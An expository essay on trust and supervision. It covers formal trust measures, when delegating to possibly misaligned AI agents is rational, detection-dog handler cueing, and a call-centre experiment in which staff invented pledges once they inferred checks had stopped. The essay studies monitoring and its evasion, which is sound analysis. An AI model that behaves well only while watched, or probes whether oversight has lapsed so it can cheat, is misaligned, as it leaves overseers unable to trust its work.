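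Nothing in the account requires the curve to be cubic, and the formula ignores what the principal could gain or lose. Ten hours checking a plumber's work would be excessive for a dripping tap but modest for a hospital's plumbing. In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) built a measure that takes these gains and losses into account.

They define monitoring as the supervision a principal plans to carry out, using her own resources, to find out how the work is going and to intervene. Checking references beforehand does not count. The agent's fear of a bad reputation counts only if the principal uses resources to publicise the agent's conduct. Principal and agent must also share the goal, which excludes Kant's neighbours and would exclude a burglar who relies on the watchman going home.

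Let m be the cost of the planned monitoring and $p(m)$ the principal's confidence that the agent will succeed if she spends that much. G is her gain from success and L her loss from failure. The stakes are what she expects to get out of the task:

$$S = p(m)\,G - (1 - p(m))\,L$$

For any task with positive stakes, the measure of trust has to satisfy two axioms:

- **M1.** If the function p stays the same, more monitoring means less trust.
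- **M2.** If monitoring stays the same, higher stakes mean more trust.

The function p describes how reliable the principal thinks the agent is at every level of monitoring she might choose, including none. Her confidence is the value of p at the level she chooses. When she doubles her checks, her confidence goes up but her trust goes down, because the added confidence comes only from the checks.

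Many formulas would satisfy these axioms. Loi and colleagues pick one by assuming that a little extra monitoring reduces trust, t, by an amount that depends on how much trust there was and on the stakes:

$$\frac{dt}{dm} = -\frac{t^{\,q}}{S(m)}, \qquad t(0) = 1$$

The number q, which is greater than 1, controls how quickly trust drains away. For $q = 2$ the solution is

$$t(m) = \frac{1}{1 + I(m)}, \qquad I(m) = \int_0^m \frac{dx}{S(x)}$$

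Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring and approaches 0 as monitoring grows without limit. Because the measure divides by the stakes, a day of checking lowers trust less on a valuable project than on a trivial one.

#### Claire and her team

Claire, a chief executive, hands an innovation project to her staff. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She is 60 percent confident that they would succeed unwatched, and 86 percent confident if she spends $65,000 on monitoring. Her stakes are then

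$$S = 0.86 \times 150{,}000 - 0.14 \times 100{,}000 = 129{,}000 - 14{,}000 = \$115{,}000$$

To calculate her trust, Loi and colleagues draw her confidence as a straight line, $p(m) = 0.6 + m/250{,}000$, which reaches certainty at $100,000. The stakes along this line are simply $50,000 plus m, so

$$I = \ln\frac{115{,}000}{50{,}000} \approx 0.83, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1.83} \approx 0.55$$

Claire's trust is 55 percent of what it would be if she did no monitoring, as shown in the third row of the table. The other rows apply the same formulas to other cases. In the last two, Claire has a different opinion of her team.

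| Confidence if unwatched | Monitoring | Confidence with monitoring | Stakes | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | 60% | $50,000 | 1.00 |
| 60% | $20,000 | 68% | $70,000 | 0.75 |
| 60% | $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | 0.55 |
| 60% | $100,000 | 100% | $150,000 | 0.48 |
| 50% | $65,000 | 76% | $90,000 | 0.44 |
| 70% | $65,000 | 96% | $140,000 | 0.62 |

Claire becomes certain of success over the first four rows, while her trust falls by half. The last two rows show that a better opinion of the team raises her trust even though she spends the same on watching them.

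The example also shows weaknesses in the measure, which leaves the cost of monitoring out of the stakes. If Claire subtracts that cost, she expects to be $50,000 better off whether she spends nothing, $65,000 or $100,000, because the straight line makes each dollar of monitoring worth exactly one dollar. The model therefore gives her no reason to choose $65,000.

Estimating q is also a problem. A researcher would ask Claire how much she would trust her team at two very low levels of monitoring, say $100 and $200, so the measure of trust depends partly on her own report of it. The value of q affects the result, as her trust would be 0.43 with q close to 1 but 0.61 with q at 3.

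The most serious problem arises when a principal does no monitoring, because the formula then gives her a trust level of 1 whatever she thinks of the agent, as long as the stakes are positive. Suppose Claire is only 41 percent confident and too busy to check. With stakes of $2,500, her trust level is 1, compared with 0.55 when she was 86 percent confident. M2 makes no difference here, since trust is already at its maximum. Loi and colleagues accept that high trust can arise without a high opinion of the agent, for instance where close monitoring isn't feasible. But then the formula gives a high score to neglect as well as to confidence. It seems safer to read t as the amount of supervision a principal has given up, allowing for the stakes, and to look separately at why she gave it up.

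### Can a dog or a machine betray anyone?

According to Baier, people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. In her example, somebody has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They then rely on other people's fear rather than their good will. Such a customer does no monitoring, so the formula would give her a trust level of 1, which is surely wrong.

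Baier holds that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", whereas those who merely rely can only be disappointed. The philosopher Richard Holton makes a similar distinction, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on trust sets out in part. He holds that relying on something only means planning on its happening, which one can do despite having doubts, while trusting people also involves being ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

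The shop example shows that a lack of supervision does not prove trust, and betrayal is not a perfect test either. The encyclopedia entry discusses parents who leave the house to teenagers they half expect to abuse the privilege, hoping that this will make them more responsible. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust", even though the parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed if the teenagers throw a party. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for dropping Baier's words "or at least let down" and treating every breach of trust as a betrayal. It would be strange to say that a student who forgets the cactus has betrayed its owner, but the student has let the owner down.

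A guide dog is a borderline case on this test, because we can't tell from its behaviour whether it stops at low branches for its handler's sake. A sprinkler has no good will, so on Baier's view nobody can trust it.

Fossa (2019), in *«I Don't trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, reaches the same conclusion about artificial agents in general. People rely on the machine itself rather than trust it, but it also links them to the people who designed, made, sold and deployed it, whom they can trust. For example, a passenger in a lift relies on the cable and trusts the engineer who inspected it.

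Fossa's account explains why people feel wronged when a product fails, and it identifies someone who can answer their complaints. It would also cover a handler's first weeks with a dog, when most of her confidence is in the school. After some years she can rely on the dog's own record. *Keep Trusting* defends the middle position that trust in AI systems and trust between persons are distinct notions with a common core. Giving up supervision is a plausible candidate for that core because a principal can do it, and measure it, with a person, a dog or a program, whereas betrayal requires somebody who could have cared.

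### Agents that are not worth correcting

Loi and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands feedback and forgets corrections, so supervising it is a waste of effort. It can do simple jobs in its own clumsy way, and the principal lets it do them unsupervised. If it became more conscientious, she would have a reason to watch it more closely, because her corrections would start to work.

Their own formulas show why this happens. A principal who counts the cost of monitoring wants to make $S(m) - m$ as large as possible, so she should spend another dollar only while

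$$(G + L)\,p'(m) > 1$$

Here $p'(m)$ is the confidence gained by spending one more dollar on supervision. It is small for an excellent agent, which has little room to improve, and for a hopeless one, which cannot improve. A sensible principal therefore supervises only the agents in between, so an observer who saw only how much she supervised each agent could not tell her best from her worst.

For this reason Loi and colleagues do not define trustworthiness as whatever makes monitoring uneconomic. They suggest that an agent's conscientiousness gives a different sort of reason, one that silences the thought of checking instead of outweighing it. They don't explain what makes a reason silencing, and they doubt that anyone could without appealing to trust again.

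Guide dogs are in the middle group. Handlers keep rehearsing traffic with them because the dogs learn from it, so the continued supervision, if anything, reflects well on the dog. A mail filter with no settings is at one end or the other. Its user stops checking it after a week or so, whether it is excellent or just good enough to keep.

### Supervision that builds trust

M1 treats supervision and trust as opposites. Castelfranchi and Falcone, in *Trust and control*, accept this only for what they call trust in the agent, which concerns the agent's own willingness and competence. A principal needs enough trust overall to rely on the agent, and control can supply what is missing. An owner who would not leave the student in charge of her house unsupervised might agree to the arrangement if a neighbour had a key. She would then also have to trust the neighbour, and trust the student to let the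 neighbour in.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that influences the agent, to prevent mistakes, from control that corrects mistakes, to limit the damage. If the student knows that the neighbour may call, he may water more carefully. If he floods the kitchen anyway, the neighbour can turn off the water. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can increase trust in the agent by making him more willing or more effective, though in other circumstances it reduces trust.

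This need not contradict M1, which compares levels of monitoring while holding the principal's opinion of the agent fixed. Loi and colleagues divide a long relationship into separate tasks and set the monitoring at the start of each, so what happens during one task can change the next. If Claire's $65,000 of monitoring teaches her team something, she might be 70 percent confident in them without monitoring on a similar project and decide that $20,000 of monitoring is enough. Her trust would then rise from 0.55 to 0.81. A guide dog's rehearsals at a quiet side road work similarly, since the handler supervises closely there in order to rely on the dog at a busier road.

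If the agent behaves well only while somebody is watching, the agent has learnt nothing, and the principal will need the same supervision next time. An experiment that cut supervision in call centres provides some evidence of how employees respond. An ordinary program does not perform better when observed, so checking its output makes it more trustworthy only if somebody uses the results to change it.

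### When delegation is rational

The measure of trust applies once a principal has decided to delegate. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when she should delegate. They focus on AI systems, but their examples include financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. People delegate to both despite the difference in values because the agents are better at the job.

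The principal has to weigh whether the agent's values differ from hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and how wide its reach is. Its reach is the range of options and situations open to it, which may be wider than her own.

#### Delegating any problem

Suppose first that the principal would let the agent make any decision whatever. Even if they share the same values, this requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, using a result that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. For every quantity X and every number k,

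$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{principal}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}(X) \ge k\big] \ge k$$

If she learns that the agent expects X to be at least k, she must come to expect the same, whether X concerns medicine, the weather, the price of copper or anything else.

The condition is stricter still if the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she can rationally delegate every problem only if the agent would share every strict preference between two options that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. Roughly, this is because "every problem" includes the choice between just two options on which they disagree. There the agent would pick the option she thinks worse, and its good decisions on other problems cannot make up for this, because the condition has to hold for each problem separately.

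#### Delegating one kind of problem

Delegating a single kind of decision is much easier to justify. Suppose the principal will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely and does not yet know the price. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She believes these estimates are far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the estimate is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. If the price is 50 cents, she expects the agent to buy only when it is going to rain, for an average gain of 25 cents, while deciding for herself would gain her nothing on average. At other prices, delegating is at least as good as deciding for herself. She would still disagree with some of the agent's decisions. If it estimated 60 percent and the ticket cost 90 cents, it would refuse to buy, but she would want to buy if she knew the estimate. She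 should therefore let the agent handle these bets, even though she does not totally trust it.

Better information may not make up for different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. Deciding alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob sees one of the two values not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, delegating to him would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens a bad box and sometimes refuses a good one. Her average with Bob falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

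Whether to delegate also depends on reach, meaning the options available to each party. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. Their beliefs and values are now identical. Alice would win 0.67 per box on average and Bob 1.9, so she could pay him a fee of 1 per box and still come out ahead. Greater reach can also be a reason against delegating, since an agent with more options may get into situations that the principal would never have faced. Under the general rule, the principal compares the results she expects from the agent's decisions, in the situations it would meet, with those she expects from her own decisions in the situations she would meet. Good results in some situations can then offset bad results in others, which was impossible when the agent had to be acceptable for every problem.

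These results assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and choose whatever maximises their expected benefit. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. They treat these assumptions as a best case, and argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify even then, it will be harder to justify with an agent whose aims nobody can determine. The framework also leaves out supervision. The principal chooses between the agent's decisions and her own, and cannot check the agent's work partway through. She can learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results, but this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the harm from a single failure may outweigh the benefit of what she learns.

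A guide dog's job suits narrow delegation well. The dog can see a car that its handler cannot, it wants to avoid the car as much as she does, and it can do little except stop or go round. A mail filter also has a narrow job, and at worst it hides a message. If the user also let the program answer letters and pay bills, its accuracy and aims might not change, but its record at sorting mail would be little evidence of how well it would make these new decisions.

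## Detection dogs, whose handlers cannot smell what they smell

A police officer stops a car and walks a drug-detection dog round it. The dog sits at the driver's door. The officer smells nothing, but she knows the dog is trained to sit when it smells cannabis, heroin or one of a few other drugs, so she opens the door and starts to search. In most US states, a certified dog's alert gives her the right to search the car, according to the broadcaster NPR.

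The handler is the principal and the dog is her agent, but the task she gives it is narrower than her goal. She wants to find drugs, while the dog looks for an odour, which can linger on a door handle after the drugs have gone. A research review, *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*, divides the dog's work into four parts: searching an area, locating the odour, following it to its source, and alerting only there. The handler often chooses the area, but the other three parts depend on a sense of smell she lacks.

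The handler stays with the dog throughout, sees every movement and can call it back at any time, but she cannot tell whether it is right until she has searched the car. If the dog walks past a car containing heroin, she will probably never know, because she has no reason to search it. A guide dog's handler can notice some of her dog's mistakes because she can hear the traffic.

### The alert and the training behind it

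An alert is a behaviour trainers teach the dog, such as sitting, lying down, barking or scratching. It should be obvious to anyone, but some handlers act on subtler signs. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes a Nebraska case in which a trooper testified that his dog had alerted by sniffing harder at parts of a car. The dog had been trained to scratch but had not done so, and the trooper admitted that perhaps only people who knew the dog would have noticed anything. The court wanted a sign that others could see, and excluded the evidence.

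In every search, the dog decides whether the odour is there, and the handler decides whether the dog has alerted. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explosive detection canines in the field* that only the handler's decision has any practical effect, because a handler can misread a dog that is right.

Handlers learn to read a particular dog. *You Are Not My Handler!* compared nine dogs' performance with two handlers. The dogs found more targets with the first handler, and three would not work for the second.

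Aldo, a German shepherd in Florida, had fairly typical training for a drug-detection dog. He took a 120-hour course with another handler and earned a one-year certificate from a private testing company. He then took a 40-hour refresher course with his new handler, Officer William Wheetley. The two also trained together for four hours a week. Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings and put none in others, to see whether Aldo alerted in the right places.

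Certification is common, but the certificates don't all mean the same thing. In *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed American handlers of explosives dogs. Of those who answered, 92 percent said they had to be certified, but 69 percent did not know the committee that drafts the national standards. Karpinsky and colleagues then gave 56 working teams tests based on the national standard for explosives dogs, and none would have passed. The teams did about as well in more realistic searches as in the standard's own tests, so artificial test conditions probably don't explain the failures. The researchers suspect the teams had trained on different explosive materials.

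### Eighteen teams in a church

Lisa Lit, a former detection-dog handler, worked with Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer to test how much a handler's beliefs affect the result of a search. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011) describes their experiment, for which they recruited 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies. According to AviationPros, 13 of the teams searched for drugs, three for explosives and two for both.

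The experiment took place in a church that none of the teams had visited and where nobody was likely to have kept drugs or explosives. The researchers left one of four rooms as it was and put up a piece of red construction paper in another. In a third, they hid sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs. In the fourth, they put the red paper where they had hidden the food or toy.

The researchers hid no drugs or explosives anywhere, so they counted every alert as a mistake. But they told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the scent's location in two of the rooms, according to their university (UC Davis, 2011). To keep up the pretence, an experimenter carried containers of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms at the start of each day.

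Each of the 18 teams searched each room twice, for five minutes at a time, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers called 225 alerts. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011) reports that only 21 searches, about 15 percent, produced no alerts. One team appears to have called none, which would account for eight of those 21 searches and leave 13 out of 136 for the other 17 teams.

The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but clean searches were more common in the two rooms without red paper. In the rooms that had it, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and more than at the hidden sausages and tennis balls. Other alerts were scattered widely, which suggests that the dogs weren't just alerting where earlier dogs had.

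The paper thus affected where handlers called alerts more than how many they called. False beliefs may not have caused all 225. The handlers thought that any of the rooms might contain a target, including the one without paper or decoys. Without searches in which they expected to find nothing, nobody can say how many alerts the same teams would have called anyway. But the experiment is good evidence that a handler's belief about where a scent is can influence where the team reports it.

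### The dog's mistake or the handler's

The paper could have had this effect in at least three ways. The handler might have slowed down beside it, and the dog might have sat in response. Trainers call this cueing, and handlers can do it without knowing. Papet, who trains and tests dog teams, has seen them do it by staring at a hiding place, tapping a surface or tightening the leash. Or the dog might have sniffed the paper slightly longer than usual, and the handler, expecting an alert, might have taken this for one. Or the handler might have called an alert knowing the dog had not given one.

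The design cannot separate these explanations, because observers wrote down the alerts that handlers called without judging whether the dogs had alerted, and nobody filmed the searches. Lit has said that someone should repeat the experiment with cameras.

The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. Not telling handlers where a scent might be would reduce cueing and wishful interpretation. Counting only a plain, visible alert would deal with wishful interpretation and false claims, but not cueing, because a cued dog really does sit down. In all three cases the handler takes back, often without realizing it, the one decision she needed the dog to make.

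UC Davis compares the results to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to count but was responding to tiny movements of its trainer and other onlookers. Unlike Hans's audience, a police officer needs the animal's apparent skill to be real. If her dog only reflects her suspicion, its alert gives her no new reason to search.

Ensminger and Papet argue that the bag of gunpowder used in the experiment may have left an odour behind, since it held about 170 grams and many trainers use ten or less. They also object that the researchers didn't test any rooms where the containers had never been, that the test rooms contained art supplies, and that some dogs alerted to a first-aid kit. Lit and colleagues had already answered part of this in their paper, noting that no dog alerted around the door where the containers had stood. Stray odour might account for some of the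 225 alerts, but it would hardly explain why they clustered at the red paper, unless the paper itself carried the odour.

A stronger objection is that the handlers in the experiment were in a position like that of police who have watched someone load marijuana into a car and then send for a dog, whereas at most traffic stops the officer has only a hunch. Ensminger and Papet therefore think courts should weigh the study but not use it to dismiss dog evidence in general.

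Many trainers and handlers denounced the study, and Lit, who calls it "a real career-ender", could not get them to cooperate in further research.

### Tests in which nobody knows the answer

Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) published a follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. They filmed 20 professional teams and 39 that compete in scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas, and only the first two contained a target. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were two targets and one empty area, and did not tell the others how many of each there were.

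In the empty area, 40 percent of the professional teams and 51 percent of the sport teams called a false alert, and whether the handlers knew the number of targets made no significant difference. Eight of the sport handlers who knew the number had already found both targets, and two of those eight still called an alert in the last area.

This result suggests that false alerts are common even when nobody has misled the handler, but it does not refute Lit and colleagues. The two groups of handlers reported similar expectations about the last area, so the instructions may not have changed their beliefs, and nobody had pointed them to a particular spot. The films also showed that when professional teams missed a target, the dogs had sniffed it for about nine seconds longer than a comparable spot nearby. The dogs had apparently noticed something but not shown it clearly enough for their handlers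 to call it.

A double-blind test, in which neither the handler nor the examiner knows where the target is, can keep the handler's beliefs from affecting the result. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed one for a dog association in the Pacific Northwest. He rolls dice to decide where to hide the drugs, so sometimes there are none in several searches in a row. Helfers told NPR that some new teams failed a similar series of empty searches at another event because they "didn't trust their dog". He thinks they kept circling the car until they saw something that wasn't there.

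Claire's monitoring always raised her team's chance of success, but a handler who keeps taking her dog back to the same door may increase the chance of a mistake.

DeChant and colleagues also compared double-blind searches with searches in which the examiner knew the answer, and found no significant difference in accuracy. But their examiner was a researcher who knew about cueing, and a less careful examiner might reveal more. Other researchers still guard against cueing. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, handlers of explosives dogs turned their backs until a light showed whether the alert was right. The operator, who followed the search by video, did not know where the target was either. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* describes double-blind tests as the last step in certifying dogs for work against wildlife trafficking.

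### Hungry dogs

Dogs can also have their own reasons to give false alerts. Adelaide University's *Hungry scent detection dogs more likely to ‘cry wolf’* (2026) describes an experiment in which six dogs worked for treats on an automated apparatus, some days before breakfast and some days after. They identified the target about 90 percent of the time in both conditions but gave more false alarms when hungry.

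One explanation, from the University of Waikato thesis *The breakfast effect revisited*, is that food is worth more to a hungry dog, so the dog responds to a wider range of smells in the hope of earning some. The dogs in the thesis also became better at rejecting wrong smells as they ate more rewards.

The study tested only six dogs in a laboratory, so its evidence is limited, and the researchers do not recommend feeding dogs a large meal before every job. Still, the result shows a conflict of interest of the kind Jensen and Meckling described, since the handler wants to find drugs and the dog wants a treat. A handler who counted only successful finds would not notice the problem, because hunger did not affect them. Some handlers may make it worse. Erowid reports that the New South Wales Ombudsman found police rewarding dogs whether or not their alerts were right.

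### *Florida v. Harris*

In 2006 Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley then searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

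Harris asked the courts to exclude the evidence from the first search. Police need probable cause to search a vehicle this way, which means a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The courts had to decide whether Aldo's alert gave police probable cause.

Florida's Supreme Court ruled that it had not. It required the state to produce all of the following:

- the dog's training and certification records, with an explanation of what they meant
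- records of the dog's performance in the field, including alerts after which police found nothing
- evidence of the handler's training and experience
- any other objective evidence of the dog's reliability

Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. The Florida judges thought full records could show whether a handler was cueing the dog, or whether the dog could not tell old odours from actual drugs.

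The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in 2013. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rejects any fixed checklist for judging a dog's reliability. A court can presume that a dog's alert gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. The defendant can then challenge the tests, question the handler about the dog's record, or argue that the handler cued the alert.

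Kagan preferred controlled tests to field records for two reasons. Police rarely discover the drugs that a dog misses, so the records understate those errors. A dog that alerts to a car in which police find no drugs may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, so the records overstate false alerts. Harris used methamphetamine regularly and had probably left its odour on the handle. If so, Aldo did his task correctly both times, although the officer found no drugs.

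These are good reasons for testing dogs under controlled conditions, but a test is useful only if it is well designed, and the ruling does not require blind tests. Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo had done enough blind tests, but raised the issue too late for the court to consider it. Kagan also argued that police have a strong incentive to train dogs well, because inaccurate dogs waste time and create risks. Andy Falco, a former police handler who now testifies for defendants, told NPR that departments care more about how many cars they stop and how much money they seize. A department that can keep seized cash may not mind some wasted searches.

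### How often an alert is right

Even an accurate dog can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose that 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint and 5 percent carry drugs. The dog alerts on 90 percent of those cars and on 10 percent of the rest. It therefore alerts on 45 of the 50 cars with drugs and on 95 of the 950 without, so only 45 of its 140 alerts are right:

$$P(\text{drugs} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32$$

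The alert is still informative because it raises the probability of drugs from 5 percent to 32 percent. The table shows how this result changes with the figures, which are all invented.

| Cars with drugs | Alerts on those cars | Alerts on other cars | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 5% | 99% | 99% | 5% |

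In the fourth row, officers use the dog only on cars they have good reason to suspect, so a larger share of its alerts are right. In the last row, the dog alerts whenever its handler expects it to, so an alert does not change the probability.

These two situations can be hard to tell apart at the roadside. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, told NPR that his department mainly uses dogs to confirm suspicions, and that the dogs alert about 99 percent of the time. Either the officers are nearly always right or the dogs are following their lead. Ensminger and Papet quote an Arizona judge who, faced with a similar record, wondered why anyone would need a dog if virtually every vehicle smelled of drugs.

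Actual success rates are often low. Erowid cites a *Chicago Tribune* analysis in which 44 percent of alerts on cars led to drugs or paraphernalia, and the New South Wales review, in which police found drugs in 26 percent of searches that followed an alert. The dog in the example would produce these rates if about 8 percent of the cars and 4 percent of the people it sniffed were carrying drugs, so the figures don't prove that the dogs were bad at detecting them.

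This supports Kagan's view that field records are a poor measure of how well a dog detects scents. But the officer needs to know how likely it is that this car contains evidence, which also depends on how common evidence is in similar cars. She can't get that likelihood from a certificate. Full field records would give her at least a rough estimate, which is a better reason to keep them than the one the Florida court relied on.

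### Who answers for a false alert or a bite

A Nebraska appeals court observed that dogs "cannot talk or be cross-examined", so the handler has to testify in the dog's place. The handler can describe the training and what the dog did, but not what it smelled. If the court is not satisfied, it can exclude the evidence, as it did in a case where the dog only sniffed harder.

Courts mostly examine alerts that led to successful searches. When a search finds nothing, the driver faces no charges and has no evidence to exclude, so no judge asks the handler about the alert. Wheetley's records also left out these searches.

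The law deals more directly with bites. Under the traditional common-law rule, anyone who keeps a wild animal must pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful. The keeper of a domestic animal is liable without fault only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim must prove negligence. Many US states have made dog owners liable even for a first bite, though some, including California, exempt police dogs in certain kinds of work. German law also makes keepers liable without fault, but people who keep a domestic animal for their work can escape liability by showing that they took proper care.

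A police dog's keeper is usually the police force, which may also have to pay damages as the handler's employer if the handler was careless. If an officer orders a dog to bite, American courts treat the bite as the officer's own use of force and ask whether it was reasonable.

Liability without fault requires someone to pay for harm but not to explain it. The common-law rule for domestic animals requires a little more explanation, because liability depends on what the keeper knew about the animal's record. No similar rule covers a detection dog's false alerts. If the alert gave the officer probable cause, the search was lawful even though she found nothing, and the driver usually has no claim against anyone.

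## An experiment that cut supervision in call centres

Unlike detection dogs, employees usually know whether someone checks their work, and they can change what they do when the checks stop. In 1994 an American company that raised money for charities by telephone tested how much its staff would change. It secretly varied how often they could be caught inventing donations. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses the results.

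The company's staff at 16 call centres phoned people to ask for donations and recorded any pledges. Each employee earned a basic wage and a bonus based on the number of pledges they recorded. The company paid this bonus before the donors' money arrived, because collecting it took weeks or months and the computers could not link an unpaid pledge to the employee who had reported it. The chief executive also thought it wrong to make staff bear the risk that a donor would not pay. An employee could therefore earn more by recording pledges that nobody had made.

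To limit this, headquarters phoned some of the supposed donors again within hours. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. It treated donors who had changed their minds as bad luck. At the end of each week, headquarters told employees and their supervisors about the bad pledges it had found and deducted them from the employees' bonuses. Employees were not seriously disciplined for a few suspicious pledges, since an honest employee could have some too, but they could be fired for an unusually large number. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible.

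### How the company hid the change

Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had reduced the share of pledges it checked from 25 percent to 15 and then 10 percent at every site. On 1 June it cut the rate to 5 percent at 12 sites and used the savings to check 25 percent at the other four. Staff at these four test sites heard about only some of the results, so the checks seemed rarer than they were. The table shows the rate that staff at each test site could observe.

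| Test site | First eight weeks | Remaining weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 10% |

The experiment lasted 14 weeks, and neither the staff nor their immediate supervisors knew about it. At Site D, headquarters at first monitored staff more closely than it had for months, checking a quarter of all pledges, but it reported nothing, so staff seemed to be working unsupervised.

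This separates two effects of supervision that normally go together. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguished control that influences an agent from control that corrects mistakes. The unreported checks could do neither, but the company learned from them how staff behaved when they had no sign of being checked. Because the company had not given up any supervision at the test sites, the experiment measures how employees respond to the supervision they can see, not how they respond to being trusted.

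### What staff did when the checks seemed to stop

When the checking rate visible to staff was zero, the ratio of suspicious pledges to verified ones was about 0.03 higher than when the visible rate was 25 percent. The average ratio was 0.02. For an employee with 120 verified pledges a week, an increase of 0.03 means almost four more suspicious ones.

At other rates the results are less tidy. The next table gives the estimated increase in the ratio, again compared with 25 percent checks.

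| Rate staff could observe | Four test sites | All 16 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 15% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

At the test sites, checking 2 percent of pledges seems to have worked about as well as checking 10 percent. But the estimate for 5 percent more than doubles when the other 12 sites are included, and it makes little sense that checking 5 percent would deter people less than checking 2 percent. With so few sites at the lowest rates, local differences could easily produce this pattern. The increase at zero percent is much clearer than the lowest rate that would have prevented it.

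The researchers also tracked individual staff, surveying them at the test sites as the experiment began. Nearly everyone answered, encouraged by a $100 raffle. Between the first and second weeks, suspicious pledges recorded by the 39 respondents at Site D rose from 81 to 124. Pledges that donors merely cancelled fell from 40 to 27 over the same period, so donors changing their minds does not explain the rise.

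Headquarters knew about suspicious pledges that it had not reported, so the researchers could see what employees did after getting away with one. Each unreported suspicious pledge in the first week was followed by about 1.3 suspicious pledges in the second. Some of this is probably habit, since a person who invents pledges one week may well do so the next, whatever headquarters reports. Nagin and colleagues therefore also made estimates based on the check rates the company had set. Over the whole experiment, they found 0.7 to 0.8 more suspicious pledges for each unreported one. These estimates are a better guide to the effect of getting away with it, which is still large.

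Sixteen of the 39 respondents at Site D had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first, compared with 9 of 27 at Site C, where the observable rate had stayed at 10 percent. The sites differed more in the size of the increase, which was 43 pledges at Site D and 11 at Site C. A few people accounted for much of the total. In a later sample from the test sites, the median employee had almost no suspicious pledges in a typical week, while an employee near the top of the range had about three to ten.

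### How three colleagues could notice

Nobody told the staff at Site D that the checks had stopped, yet some responded within a week or two. Nagin and colleagues worked out how they might have noticed. Suppose an employee makes 120 good calls and invents four pledges in a week, headquarters checks 10 percent, and 8 percent of good calls look suspicious when checked. Each invented pledge has a 0.9 chance of escaping a check. Each good call has a 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 chance of coming back as suspicious. The chance of a week with no suspicious pledges reported is then

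$$0.9^4 \times 0.992^{120} \approx 0.66 \times 0.38 \approx 0.25$$

One clean week would not surprise this employee. But if three such colleagues compare notes and find that all of them had one, the chance of this happening under the old rate is

$$0.25^3 \approx 0.016$$

They could reasonably conclude that headquarters had stopped checking, or nearly so.

The assumed 8 percent is too high, however, because suspicious pledges of every kind averaged about 2 per 100 verified ones. If 2 percent of good calls look suspicious, the chance of a clean week rises to 52 percent, and the chance that three colleagues all have one is about 14 percent. They would need to compare two weeks, or find three more colleagues, to be similarly confident. Reports of ordinary cancellations also stopped at Site D, which would have made the change easier to spot.

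An honest employee would have had much less evidence of whether anyone was checking. With no invented pledges and the same 2 percent, 79 percent of weeks would be clean even if headquarters checked a tenth of the calls. Employees who were already cheating were therefore the most likely to discover that nobody was checking.

### Three explanations of cheating

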